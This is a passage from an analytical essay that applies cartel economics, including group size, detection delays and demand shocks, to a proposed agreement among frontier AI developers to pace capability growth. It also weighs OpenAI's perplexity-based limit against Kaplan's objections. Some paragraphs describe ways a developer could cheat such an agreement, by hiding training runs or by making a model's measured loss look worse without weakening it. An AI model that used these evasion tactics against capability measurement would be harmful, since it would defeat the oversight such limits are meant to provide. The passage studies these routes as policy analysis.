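One reason is that firms in a very concentrated market may not need a cartel. Two or three rivals can often collude tacitly, and only those that fail at this have to make an explicit agreement and risk prosecution. The small cartels in the data may therefore come from the small groups that found cooperation difficult.

The large cartels in the samples are also a selected group. Modern international cartels with more than about half a dozen members nearly always had a trade association or a government helping to run the agreement. Large groups without that help presumably fell apart early or never started, so they are missing from the samples.

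How long a cartel lasts can also affect how many firms are in its industry. Because high prices keep weak producers in business, a cartel that lasts fifteen years may end up with more firms in its industry than one that collapsed in its second year. A researcher who then compares the number of firms with cartel lifespans will find that large groups last, even though they became large because the cartel lasted.

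*In Which Industries Is Collusion More Likely?* (Symeonidis, 1999) uses unusually good data to answer some of these questions. The British Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956 required firms to register agreements that restrained competition. At the time such agreements were neither illegal nor enforceable in court, and most firms registered them because nobody knew how strictly judges would apply the new law. Symeonidis could therefore compare industries with and without cartels, whereas studies of prosecutions cover only industries that had one.

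Symeonidis classed an industry as collusive if significant restrictions covered more than half of its sales, and as competitive if they covered less than a tenth. Without the doubtful cases, the sample had 151 industries, 71 collusive and 80 competitive. The five largest firms held 61 per cent of sales in the average collusive industry and 52 per cent in the average competitive one.

Most of this apparent support for the textbook disappears after controlling for capital intensity, the amount of plant and machinery an industry needs. Industries with expensive plants tend to be concentrated, and they are also hard to enter. Symeonidis suggests that difficult entry, rather than concentration itself, may help cartels.

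In the simpler estimates, collusion becomes more likely as the five-firm share grows, peaks at a share between 54 and 61 per cent, and then becomes less likely. The coefficients of one version imply that an industry with a 70 per cent chance of having a cartel at the peak would have about a one in three chance if its five-firm share were either 20 or 90 per cent.

There are two possible explanations for the falling part. Very concentrated industries often contain one dominant firm and several small ones, which may find it hard to agree with each other. Firms in these industries may also be able to manage without a formal cartel. The second explanation is consistent with the data on ten industries that had registered no agreements but that buyers or other observers suspected of collusion. Their average five-firm share was 65 per cent, higher than in either of the main groups.

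The curve is limited evidence about how long cartels last. To deal with reverse causation, Symeonidis ran a second set of estimates that replaced each industry's actual concentration with the level predicted from its other characteristics, such as market size. The rise and fall became weaker and mostly lost statistical significance, and Symeonidis concluded that there was no clear link. The study also measures whether an industry had a cartel, not how long the cartel lasted.

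### Small groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid most of these problems, because the researcher decides how many firms there are and whether they may talk. In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001), participants played firms that chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Pairs managed some collusion. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that each pursue only their own profit, and groups of four or five never colluded.

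Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran the game for 1,200 periods, which gave players more practice. Pairs gradually moved towards collusion, but no group of four settled into it.

None of these participants could talk to each other, as cartel members do. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared markets of two, four, six and eight firms with and without conversation. In each period, 300 simulated customers bought from whichever firm asked the lowest price, provided it was no more than 100, and production cost nothing. In the talking condition, participants first had a minute to exchange typed messages. Each game ran for at least 20 periods and then continued with a probability of five in six after every period. That probability serves as the discount factor, so *d* was about 0.83. This was comfortably above the threshold for collusion among two or four firms and exactly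 at the threshold for six. Eight firms would need 0.875, so they should have been unable to collude.

Talking raised profits in groups of every size, including groups of eight. Smaller groups did better whether or not they could talk. The gain from talking was largest in medium-sized groups, presumably because pairs can often cooperate without talking and groups of eight struggle to cooperate even when they can negotiate. Groups also kept colluding after the experimenters stopped letting them exchange messages.

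*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a later experiment that returned to firms choosing quantities. Pairs were again better at colluding without talking, but once participants could talk, group size (two, four or six) made no significant difference. A likely reason this conflicts with the earlier result is that cheating was less tempting. In the earlier game, a firm that undercut the others by a single unit took every customer. A firm that produces a little extra gains much less, so a larger group can tolerate the risk that someone will cheat.

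This partly explains why field studies of cartels find that the number of firms has only a weak effect. Cartel members communicate by definition, and the number of firms may matter mainly when firms can't talk to each other.

The kind of communication also matters. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* reports experiments in which firms could only announce prices, without committing to them. Announcements helped them reach a high price only when there were two firms and they were alike. Public calls for restraint by the heads of AI companies are more like these announcements than like negotiation, and there are more than two such companies, which differ in strength.

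Most of these participants were students playing for small sums (£13.71 on average in Fonseca and Normann's sessions). Experienced people may behave differently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that one earlier experiment found more collusion among pairs than among trios, but the difference was not significant in the experiment's sample of managers.

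### Unequal members

So far every firm has had the same share. Suppose instead that member *i* receives a share *s* of the joint profit under the agreement but could take the whole market by defecting. Its constraint is

*d* ≥ 1 − *s*

If three firms hold shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the largest needs a discount factor of only 0.4 to keep to an agreement, but the smallest needs 0.9, as much as a member of a cartel of ten equal firms. The agreement therefore depends on the smallest firm. The others can persuade it to stay by giving it more than its present share, if they can agree on which of them will give up share.

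A small firm usually lacks the capacity to take the whole market. If it can serve only a fraction *k* of customers, the constraint becomes *d* ≥ 1 − *s*/*k*. A firm with a tenth of the profit and the capacity to serve a fifth of the market needs a *d* of only 0.5. A member therefore threatens the agreement most when it has a small share and a lot of spare capacity.

Differences in cost make it harder to agree on a price, but a strong member can hold a group together. Saudi Arabia has done this in OPEC by cutting its own output when demand was weak. In the European cartel for pre-insulated pipes, the producer Løgstør rejected the terms of ABB, the industry leader. ABB reacted angrily and prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent, but the producers kept meeting and the cartel survived. A leader that large is also hard for the others to punish if it cheats. Theorists therefore have no settled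 prediction about how inequality among members affects a cartel's survival, and the duration studies haven't tested it directly.

Individual refusals are more informative. One producer's refusal ended the aluminium phosphide cartel, and Monsanto's refusal weakened the methionine cartel. Monsanto had a new liquid form of methionine and correctly believed that it could beat the cartel's members in open competition. Both cartels had enough willing members, but each lacked one firm that expected to do better alone.

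Economists call such a firm a maverick. Baker (2002) pointed out that when a more cooperative rival buys the maverick, concentration goes up and collusion becomes easier, so researchers can mistakenly credit the rise in concentration rather than the loss of the maverick.

### Counting the frontier developers

The number of frontier developers depends on how the frontier is defined. On a narrow definition, a frontier developer is one whose best public model leads, or nearly leads, on broad tests of ability. In December 2026, three companies qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Three equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to sustain an agreement.

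A wider definition includes any developer that could plausibly reach today's frontier within a year if the leaders stood still. This definition matters more for a pacing agreement, because these companies could overtake a paused leader. It adds SpaceXAI, Meta and at least three Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot), whose published models trail the leaders by some months. The total is then eight or more developers, which gives a threshold of at least 0.875. The count is rough because nobody outside these companies knows how good their unreleased models are.

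The difference between three and eight firms matters most if developers are impatient. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, an agreement among three firms could survive a delay of about four years between a breach and the response, and an agreement among eight could survive 17 months. But a developer that fears a technical upheaval may discount its future profits much more. At 50 per cent a year, the longest delay an agreement could survive falls to one year for three firms and four months for eight.

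Usage is concentrated among the top developers. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (October 2026). Weekly and monthly figures aren't directly comparable, but a company has at least as many users in a month as in a week, so OpenAI has at least about 54 per cent of the two services' combined audience, counting people who use both twice. Anthropic is stronger in revenue than in audience. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at 100 billion dollars by July.

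The capability gap between developers depends on the test. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap is much smaller on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both November 2026) give 79 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 70.3 per cent for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra under standard conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Rivals that each win a different test will find it hard to agree on who is ahead, and therefore on who should give up more.

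Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to spare capacity, and developers rank differently on computing power than on the quality of their models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre then in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts. One site is not a company's whole capacity, but this one is enough to train a very large model.

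Frontier AI scores "unclear" on the number of firms. The narrower definition counts only three developers, but the duration studies don't show that small cartels last longer, and the wider definition counts too many developers for theory to suggest that an agreement would last. Frontier AI also scores "unclear" on inequality between firms. The developers are plainly unequal, but the evidence that inequality breaks up cartels comes from theory and a handful of cases.

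Which developer has the most to gain by refusing an agreement depends on the kind of limit it sets. Suppose a leader is at 100 on a capability scale and a follower is at 80. If both may advance by ten points a year, the follower stays 20 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. A well-funded follower has the most to gain by refusing such terms. SpaceXAI fits that description best, since it has large computing capacity but is not among the top three. Its leadership has endorsed slower development, but did so before anyone had proposed terms that would bind it. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling of 110, the follower can advance by 30 points and the leader by only ten. The leader then has the most to lose by joining, as Monsanto did with its better product. Amodei has proposed limits on the rate of progress, while OpenAI has argued for limits on the level of capability, so the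 two companies would have to agree on the kind of limit before they could ask anyone else to join.

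## Does it matter how alike the products are and how quickly a breach shows?

Rivals who agree on a limit each need a way to tell whether the others are keeping to it. This is easiest when their products are alike. If every member of a cartel sells the same grade of cement, they need to agree on only one price, and any lower price is a breach. Members that build machines to order need a rule for pricing every variation, and a low bid may just mean a simpler machine.

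Similar products also make cheating more tempting, because customers who see no difference between suppliers will all move to the cheapest. Economists disagree about which effect is stronger.

### Why the theory is divided

The general incentive constraint, *d* ≥ (*B* − *K*)/(*B* − *A*), can support either view. If two firms each earn 50 under the agreement (*K*), the minimum *d* depends on what a cheating firm earns during a breach (*B*) and afterwards (*A*).

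| Products | *B* | *A* | Threshold for *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Different, and a cheat wins few customers | 60 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Different, and a cheat wins many customers | 80 | 40 | 0.75 |

When products differ, loyal customers limit both a cheat's gain and its later punishment, so the threshold can move either way. (The profits are invented, but nothing about them is far-fetched.)

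Levenstein and Suslow report that much of the theoretical literature predicts that product differences help collusion by limiting what a firm can gain from cheating. Rhee and Thomadsen (2004) showed that these differences can instead undermine collusion if the agreement costs more to run as products become less alike.

The evidence tends to suggest that similar products help cartels, but most of it concerns where cartels form rather than how long they last. Hay and Kelley (1974), who studied American prosecutions, concluded that conspiracies were most likely to form and last where firms were few, concentration was high and the product was uniform. Dick found that legal American export cartels were more likely than other export industries to ship standardised goods. Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, accepts the pattern but doubts that it predicts much, and would expect no cartel in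 the great majority of markets with only two firms, identical products and steady demand.

Cartels also form where products are very different. In the 1990s, authorities prosecuted international cartels in cement and citric acid, but also in fine-art auctions and the construction of wastewater plants. No two paintings are alike, but Christie's and Sotheby's could collude by fixing the commission they charged sellers, a percentage of the sale price, instead of agreeing on a price for each painting.

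### Meters and turbines

The American electrical equipment cartel of the 1950s had about 40 member firms and lasted eight years. Some members made standardised goods such as meters and insulators, for which they could agree on a list price and check it against what customers paid. Others made turbine generators and large switchgear to each buyer's specification. Collusion on these products was harder because the firms had to agree on what each feature was worth before they could tell whether a bid was too low.

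How the customer bought also mattered. Public agencies invited sealed bids and opened them in public, so the switchgear makers could take turns submitting the lowest bid and see at once whether anyone had undercut the firm whose turn it was. Stigler called public opening of sealed bids the ideal instrument for detecting price cuts. Private utilities negotiated confidentially, so a discount could go unnoticed, and price wars broke out more than once.

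In 1963, after the convictions, General Electric published a much simpler price book for turbine generators, with a single public multiplier that turned book prices into actual ones. It also promised that any price cut for one customer would apply to everyone who had ordered in the previous six months. Westinghouse copied the scheme, and the two companies largely avoided price-cutting for about a decade, apparently without secret meetings. The turbines were as varied as before, but the formula made their prices comparable. When firms sell unlike products, having a good common way to compare prices may matter more than how alike the products are.

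### How long can a breach stay hidden?

A larger group can tolerate less delay before it responds to a breach, and the exact limit follows from the incentive constraint. If a breach stays hidden for *T* periods, the cheat earns the whole monopoly profit Π in each of them, which is worth

Π × (1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*^(*T*−1)) = Π × (1 − *d*^*T*) / (1 − *d*)

Keeping the agreement is still worth (Π/*n*)/(1 − *d*). Setting this at least equal to the cheat's profit and cancelling Π and (1 − *d*) leaves 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *d*^*T*, or

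*d*^*T* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With five firms, the right-hand side is 0.8. If the monthly discount factor is 0.99, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 13 per cent a year, *d*^*T* falls to 0.8 after about 22 months. An agreement can survive if the firms detect breaches sooner than that.

This limit assumes that the cheating firm earns nothing once its rivals find out. If it still earns *A*, the same steps give *d*^*T* ≥ (*B* − *K*)/(*B* − *A*), and the limit shrinks quickly. The table uses the same monthly discount factor of 0.99.

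| Members | Longest tolerable secrecy if the cheat earns nothing afterwards | The same if it afterwards earns half its former share | Lowest monthly chance of exposure that still deters a cheat who would earn nothing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 months | 22 months | 2 per cent |
| 5 | 22 months | 12 months | 4 per cent |
| 8 | 13 months | 7 months | 7 per cent |

In the last column, the cheat faces a constant risk *p* of exposure each month instead of being exposed after a fixed delay. The cheat's expected profit is then Π/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)), and the agreement holds if this is no more than (Π/*n*)/(1 − *d*).

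The required chances of detection in that column look low, and they may be enough for a price cartel. If five firms face a 4 per cent monthly risk of exposure, none of them gains by cheating. But a firm that cheated anyway, out of impatience or misjudgement, would go undetected for about two years on average. A price cartel can absorb the lost sales, but a pacing agreement might not recover from two years of secret training. Its members would therefore need much faster detection than they would need just to make cheating unprofitable.

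### Sugar refiners and the next loophole

Refined sugar is about as uniform as a product can be. Most American refiners belonged to the Sugar Institute, which they set up in December 1927. The largest refiner then had a quarter of the market, and the three largest had 60 per cent. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) used detailed notes of the Institute's weekly meetings to reconstruct how it worked.

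The Institute required each refiner to announce its price openly and charge every customer the same, but it didn't fix prices or output. Any secret discount was therefore a breach. The refiners then competed on other terms of sale. They could give a favoured buyer a quantity discount, cheaper freight or free storage, or overpay a broker who passed some of the money on to the buyer. The Institute standardised these terms too, but the refiners kept finding new ones. They spent much of their meetings deciding whether some new practice counted as cheating.

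Levenstein and Suslow describe a slower version of the same process, in which cartels kept prices up for years but gradually became irrelevant as members competed in other ways. When an agreement restricts one form of competition, members gain more from competing in the ways it doesn't cover.

The sugar cartel nevertheless survived cheating by its members. Retaliation was limited, and the Institute kept going until the courts intervened. The Supreme Court ruled against its practices in 1936. Refiners could amend the rules every week, and sugar has far fewer terms of sale than an AI model has ways to improve.

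### How alike are frontier models?

The best evidence on whether customers treat AI models as interchangeable comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models there gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Some releases mostly took users from competing models, while others mostly brought in new demand. Many applications used several models at once, which suggests that the models have different strengths.

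Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that closed models kept most of the usage even though open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cost far less for similar ability. They estimated a short-run price elasticity only slightly above one, so a 10 per cent price cut raised usage by little more than 10 per cent, far less than it would in a market for identical goods.

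These customers can also switch most easily, since a developer on such a marketplace can change models by editing a line of code. People with a chat subscription, or companies that have built their procedures around one model, probably move more slowly. Both studies cover models that AI companies have since replaced, though, and a large enough jump in ability might attract customers whom a price cut would not.

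That last possibility matters most, because a developer that broke a pacing agreement would offer a better model rather than a cheaper one. Ivaldi and colleagues expect this kind of advantage to make collusion harder. Frontier AI scores "unclear" on product similarity because theory is divided, most of the evidence concerns where cartels form rather than how long they last, and the models are neither interchangeable nor clearly separate.

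### Progress that rivals can't see

Rivals can test a new model within hours of its release, but they can't see training or internal use. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, charts how Anthropic's models had improved since 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account, the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

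The August model had therefore existed for at least three months before outsiders could place it on a chart, and they could only because Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, chose to publish it. That delay is shorter than any limit in the table above. But Anthropic wasn't hiding a breach, and a company hiding one would presumably stay quiet for longer.

Large training runs might be hard to detect, even though they need a lot of computing power. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, as 机器之心 also reports. If a modern AI chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them could finish such a run in under twelve days. Outsiders might be unable to distinguish that from two weeks of heavy customer use.

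A surprisingly good release would also be ambiguous evidence of a breach. It could come from forbidden training, work the company finished before the agreement began, or a method the agreement allows. The cartel members Stigler described had the same difficulty when they lost customers and couldn't tell whether a rival had cheated.

Frontier AI scores "favourable" on visibility if the agreement limits releases. If the agreement limits training or the capability of internal models, the score is "unfavourable" unless outsiders can inspect the work, as Amodei has proposed. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels invest heavily in monitoring, which supports the link between visibility and survival, though the finding comes from case histories rather than a statistical test.

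### A common measure for unlike models

General Electric's price book let two companies compare turbines that were never quite the same. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should similarly compare their progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to set shared safety standards. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a wider call for agreed limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

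Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining.

To calculate perplexity, testers run the model on text that was not in its training data and record the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so better predictions give a lower perplexity. If the model assigned four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

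*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that developers promise not to cross certain limits until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki wants to base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", but doesn't say where the first limit should be. The article gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. These must be values of the loss, because perplexity can't go below 1.

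Even this measure isn't automatically comparable between companies. Suppose two models both give the word "sunlight" a probability of 0.25. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into "sun" and "light" and gives each a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2, although the predictions are equally good. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but companies also test on different text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the Anthropic and OpenAI curves are comparable, not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a single test set for all companies.

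### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data and the search for shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, most obviously that it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which are older OpenAI models scored on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

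The omission would have mattered a great deal in the recent past. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress made in those years. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict more now.

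In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If leading developers followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a limit on perplexity, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years across the interval. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models. The slowdown could well be smaller, because the estimate comes from a period when developers were free to work on both stages.

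Kaplan expects developers to shift their effort to reinforcement learning if a limit covers only pretraining, much as the sugar refiners turned to cheap freight. Developers have made a similar shift before. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, they increased pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then turned to reinforcement learning when further increases became harder. In a price cartel, such a shift only wastes some of the profit. Kaplan thinks that in AI development it could make models more dangerous, because reinforcement learning is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

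Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its model's loss look worse, at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every word containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Any inspector would notice that trick, but subtler ones might involve an unusual way of splitting words or a different training objective, and a company could have honest reasons for either. Inspectors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had suppressed.

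A limit on perplexity would also leave developers free to discover better training methods that they couldn't yet use. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke the agreement could apply these methods all at once and quickly return to near its old course. The temptation to cheat would therefore grow while the agreement lasted. With five firms, and if a cheating firm kept half its former profit after exposure, the agreement would hold only if a breach were discovered within about 12 months. If stored-up progress doubled the profit from a breach, that limit would fall to just over five months.

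They still support the proposal, as a first standard that developers could tighten when someone found a way round it. Kaplan would add measures of what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what a pacing agreement is meant to restrain, but they give developers more to disagree about, such as how to test a model and what a score means. The sugar refiners met weekly to settle such arguments, whereas Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would judge them.

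## Do booms, shocks and financial pressure break agreements?

Cartel members choose terms that suit the market they expect, but sales seldom match the forecast. When sales jump or collapse, members have to work out whether somebody cheated, whether the agreement is still profitable, and whether they can afford to wait. Economists disagree about whether booms or downturns are more dangerous to cartels, and the records of past cartels only partly settle the question.

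### Slumps, booms and turning points

Some price wars start because a slump in demand looks like cheating. Green and Porter (1984) modelled these wars with firms that can see only their own sales. The members may all suspect that nobody cheated, but they cut prices anyway, because a cartel that let slumps pass without a price war would have to let cheating go unpunished too.

These false alarms make an agreement harder to keep. Suppose that a slump deep enough to look like cheating arrives with probability *u* in each period, and that the price war it sets off never ends. Keeping the agreement is then worth (Π/*n*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *u*)), while defecting still brings in Π once. Keeping pays at least as well if

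*d*(1 − *u*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With five firms and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the threshold for *d* rises from 0.8 to 0.89. This is the worst case because it assumes that a price war, once started, never ends. In Green and Porter's model, a price war needs to last only long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) shows that booms can make collusion harder to sustain even when every firm observes demand perfectly. If a boom doesn't predict later demand, a firm that cheats during it gains more than usual but loses only the usual amount of profit afterwards.

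A cartel can respond by cutting its price during the boom, which reduces what a member can gain by cheating. Suppose two firms could jointly earn 120 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, with equal chances of each. If *d* is 0.52, each firm would gain too much by cheating for them to sustain the full 120 in a good year, and the most they can sustain is a joint profit of about 95. The lower price looks like a price war to an outsider, although both firms are keeping the agreement.

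Booms usually last more than one period, however. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) models firms that use current demand to predict future demand. The gain from defecting is still greatest at the top of the boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, because they have little future profit to lose. At the same level of sales, members therefore have more future profit to lose when sales are rising than when they are falling.

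Bagwell and Staiger reconciled the two results in *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997). The highest price a cartel can sustain may rise in booms if fast growth tends to persist. It may fall in booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner expected, if fast growth tends to give way to slow growth.

A pacing agreement could relax its limit whenever the temptation to break it grows, like the cartel that cuts its price in a boom. The agreement would survive, but developers would be moving faster when they had the most to gain by hurrying. A price cartel that earns 95 instead of 120 loses some money, but a pacing agreement that loosened its limits in the same proportion might no longer do anything for safety.

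### What growth adds to the arithmetic

Suppose now that demand grows steadily and that the members' joint profit rises by a fraction *g* each period. A firm that keeps the agreement earns

(Π/*n*) × (1 + *d*(1 + *g*) + *d*²(1 + *g*)² + …) = (Π/*n*) / (1 − *d*(1 + *g*))

A firm that defects earns Π today and nothing later, as before. Keeping pays at least as well if

*d*(1 + *g*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Five firms need the left side to reach 0.8. If *d* is 0.75 and profits are flat, the agreement fails. If profits grow by 10 per cent a year, the left side is 0.825 and the agreement holds. The break-even growth rate is about 6.7 per cent. If profits shrink by 10 per cent a year, the *d* that five firms need rises to 0.89, the same as with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm.

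The formula stops working when *d*(1 + *g*) reaches 1, because the sum is no longer finite. This can happen in a young industry that doubles in a year, but such growth doesn't last. Once profits level off, five firms again need a *d* of 0.8. If theirs is 0.75, they will all defect then, and if they know when that will be, each has a reason to defect before the others. Growth therefore makes up for impatience only while firms expect it to continue and expect to keep the profits.

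Rapid growth can undermine both expectations. Symeonidis points out that fast growth may come with more uncertainty about demand, which brings back the problem of false alarms. Fast growth may also attract new firms. If profits in the market grow by 10 per cent a year but new firms take a tenth of the members' profit each year, the members' own profit shrinks by 1 per cent a year (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and the five firms with a *d* of 0.75 again fail to sustain collusion. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (2014) models a market in which growth brings in a new firm, and finds that the existing firms may prefer competition to collusion.

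Symeonidis adds limited capacity as a less obvious reason. Suppose two firms can each serve 100 customers. At the cartel's price there are 120 customers this year and 200 next year. A firm that cheats now can take 40 customers from its rival. Next year both firms will be full at the cartel's price, so the victim will have no spare capacity to retaliate with.

### What the cartel records show about demand

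Suslow's study of cartels between the world wars gives the strongest evidence that shocks matter. She found that large deviations of demand from its trend, in either direction, shortened cartels' lives, and that this had a bigger effect than industry structure or how a cartel organised itself. According to Levenstein and Suslow, a British government survey from the 1940s found, without using statistics, that cartels were unstable in industries prone to "violent" changes in economic conditions, while those in matches, electric lamps and quinine stayed stable for long periods.

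The period Suslow studied included the Great Depression and ended with a world war, so her result may not apply to ordinary business cycles. Dick studied legal American export cartels from 1918 to 1965 and separated predictable changes in export prices from unpredictable ones. Cartels were more likely to fail in predictable downturns, as Haltiwanger and Harrington would expect. Unpredictable changes had no significant effect, which counts against Green and Porter.

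Laboratory evidence conflicts with Dick's result. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a study of cartels prosecuted in the United States, cites an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder (2002) in which visible downturns did little harm to collusion but hidden ones undermined it. Dick's test of Green and Porter is weaker than this experiment because he had to infer from price data what exporters had expected, while the experimenters controlled exactly what each player could see.

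Webb (1982) found that downturns did not destabilise legal German cartels before the First World War, because members could sell their surplus abroad at lower prices. During recoveries, however, the more successful firms grew tired of the cartels' restrictions and tried to escape them. This is close to Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction, and it suggests that a pacing agreement may be at risk when its strongest member is doing well.

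The evidence on growth is thinner. Jacquemin, Nambu and Dewez (1981) found that Japanese export cartels in faster-growing markets had shorter lives. Marquez found the same pattern among international cartels, but it was not statistically significant. These results don't support the simple growth formula, but they also don't show whether the cause was entry, uncertainty or limited capacity.

Symeonidis's study of British industries suggests that moderate growth could help cartels. Cartels were most common where real sales had grown by roughly 15 to 30 per cent from 1954 to 1958, or about 3.6 to 6.8 per cent a year. They were less common in industries that were stagnant, shrinking or growing faster. The gap in growth between industries with and without cartels was small and did not close in the 1960s after most of the cartels had ended, so the pattern probably did not arise because cartels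 slowed growth by raising prices.

Modern data show little sign that the economic cycle breaks agreements. Levenstein and Suslow tested several measures of the cycle on their convicted international cartels and reported no significant effect on natural death, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The hazard of natural death was 2.23 times as high in years with an American recession, but the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 6.4.

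Their measure of the gap between world output and its trend deserves more attention than they gave it. Its hazard ratio of 1.00 could hide a large effect, because the ratio is for a gap of one billion dollars and a typical gap was about 156 billion. A ratio of 1.004, for example, would round to 1.00 but would raise the hazard by 86 per cent over a gap of 156 billion dollars. The published table marks the estimate as significant, while the later American study calls it marginally significant. The estimate points to more collapses when output is above trend, which again fits Rotemberg and Saloner.

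The American study covers 247 cartels and several deeper recessions, and it found no link between the business cycle and cartel breakup either. A plausible reason for all these weak results is that everybody can see a recession, so members can discuss it and adjust their terms. A firm that suddenly loses customers in its own market has a much harder time explaining this to the others. National output is also a poor guide to demand for vitamins or steel tubes. Symeonidis reviewed the earlier literature on cartel duration and judged that its finding that uncertain demand harms cartels was "probably the most robust", but the modern studies of recessions don't really test it.

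### Large buyers

Stigler expected large customers to destabilise cartels, because one secret discount to a large customer can win a big part of the market. Dick found some support for this in export cartels, which broke up sooner when they sold mostly to a few countries, although a country is not a single buyer.

Large companies have often tolerated cartels among their suppliers. In the 1990s, members of the citric acid cartel sold to Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble, and the vitamin cartel sold to Kellogg and Tyson Foods. In their survey, Levenstein and Suslow found only one comparable case in which a large customer prompted the investigation, after a steel company complained about graphite electrodes.

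Some large buyers had reason to accept a cartel. Makers of sorbates, a type of food preservative, set a separate target price for their "ultrabig" customers. In the Netherlands, the largest road builders joined their bitumen suppliers in fixing prices, on terms that gave smaller road builders a lower rebate. Among the international cartels, those with highly concentrated customers had a hazard of natural death 0.42 times that of the others, but so few cartels had such customers that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.06 to 3.

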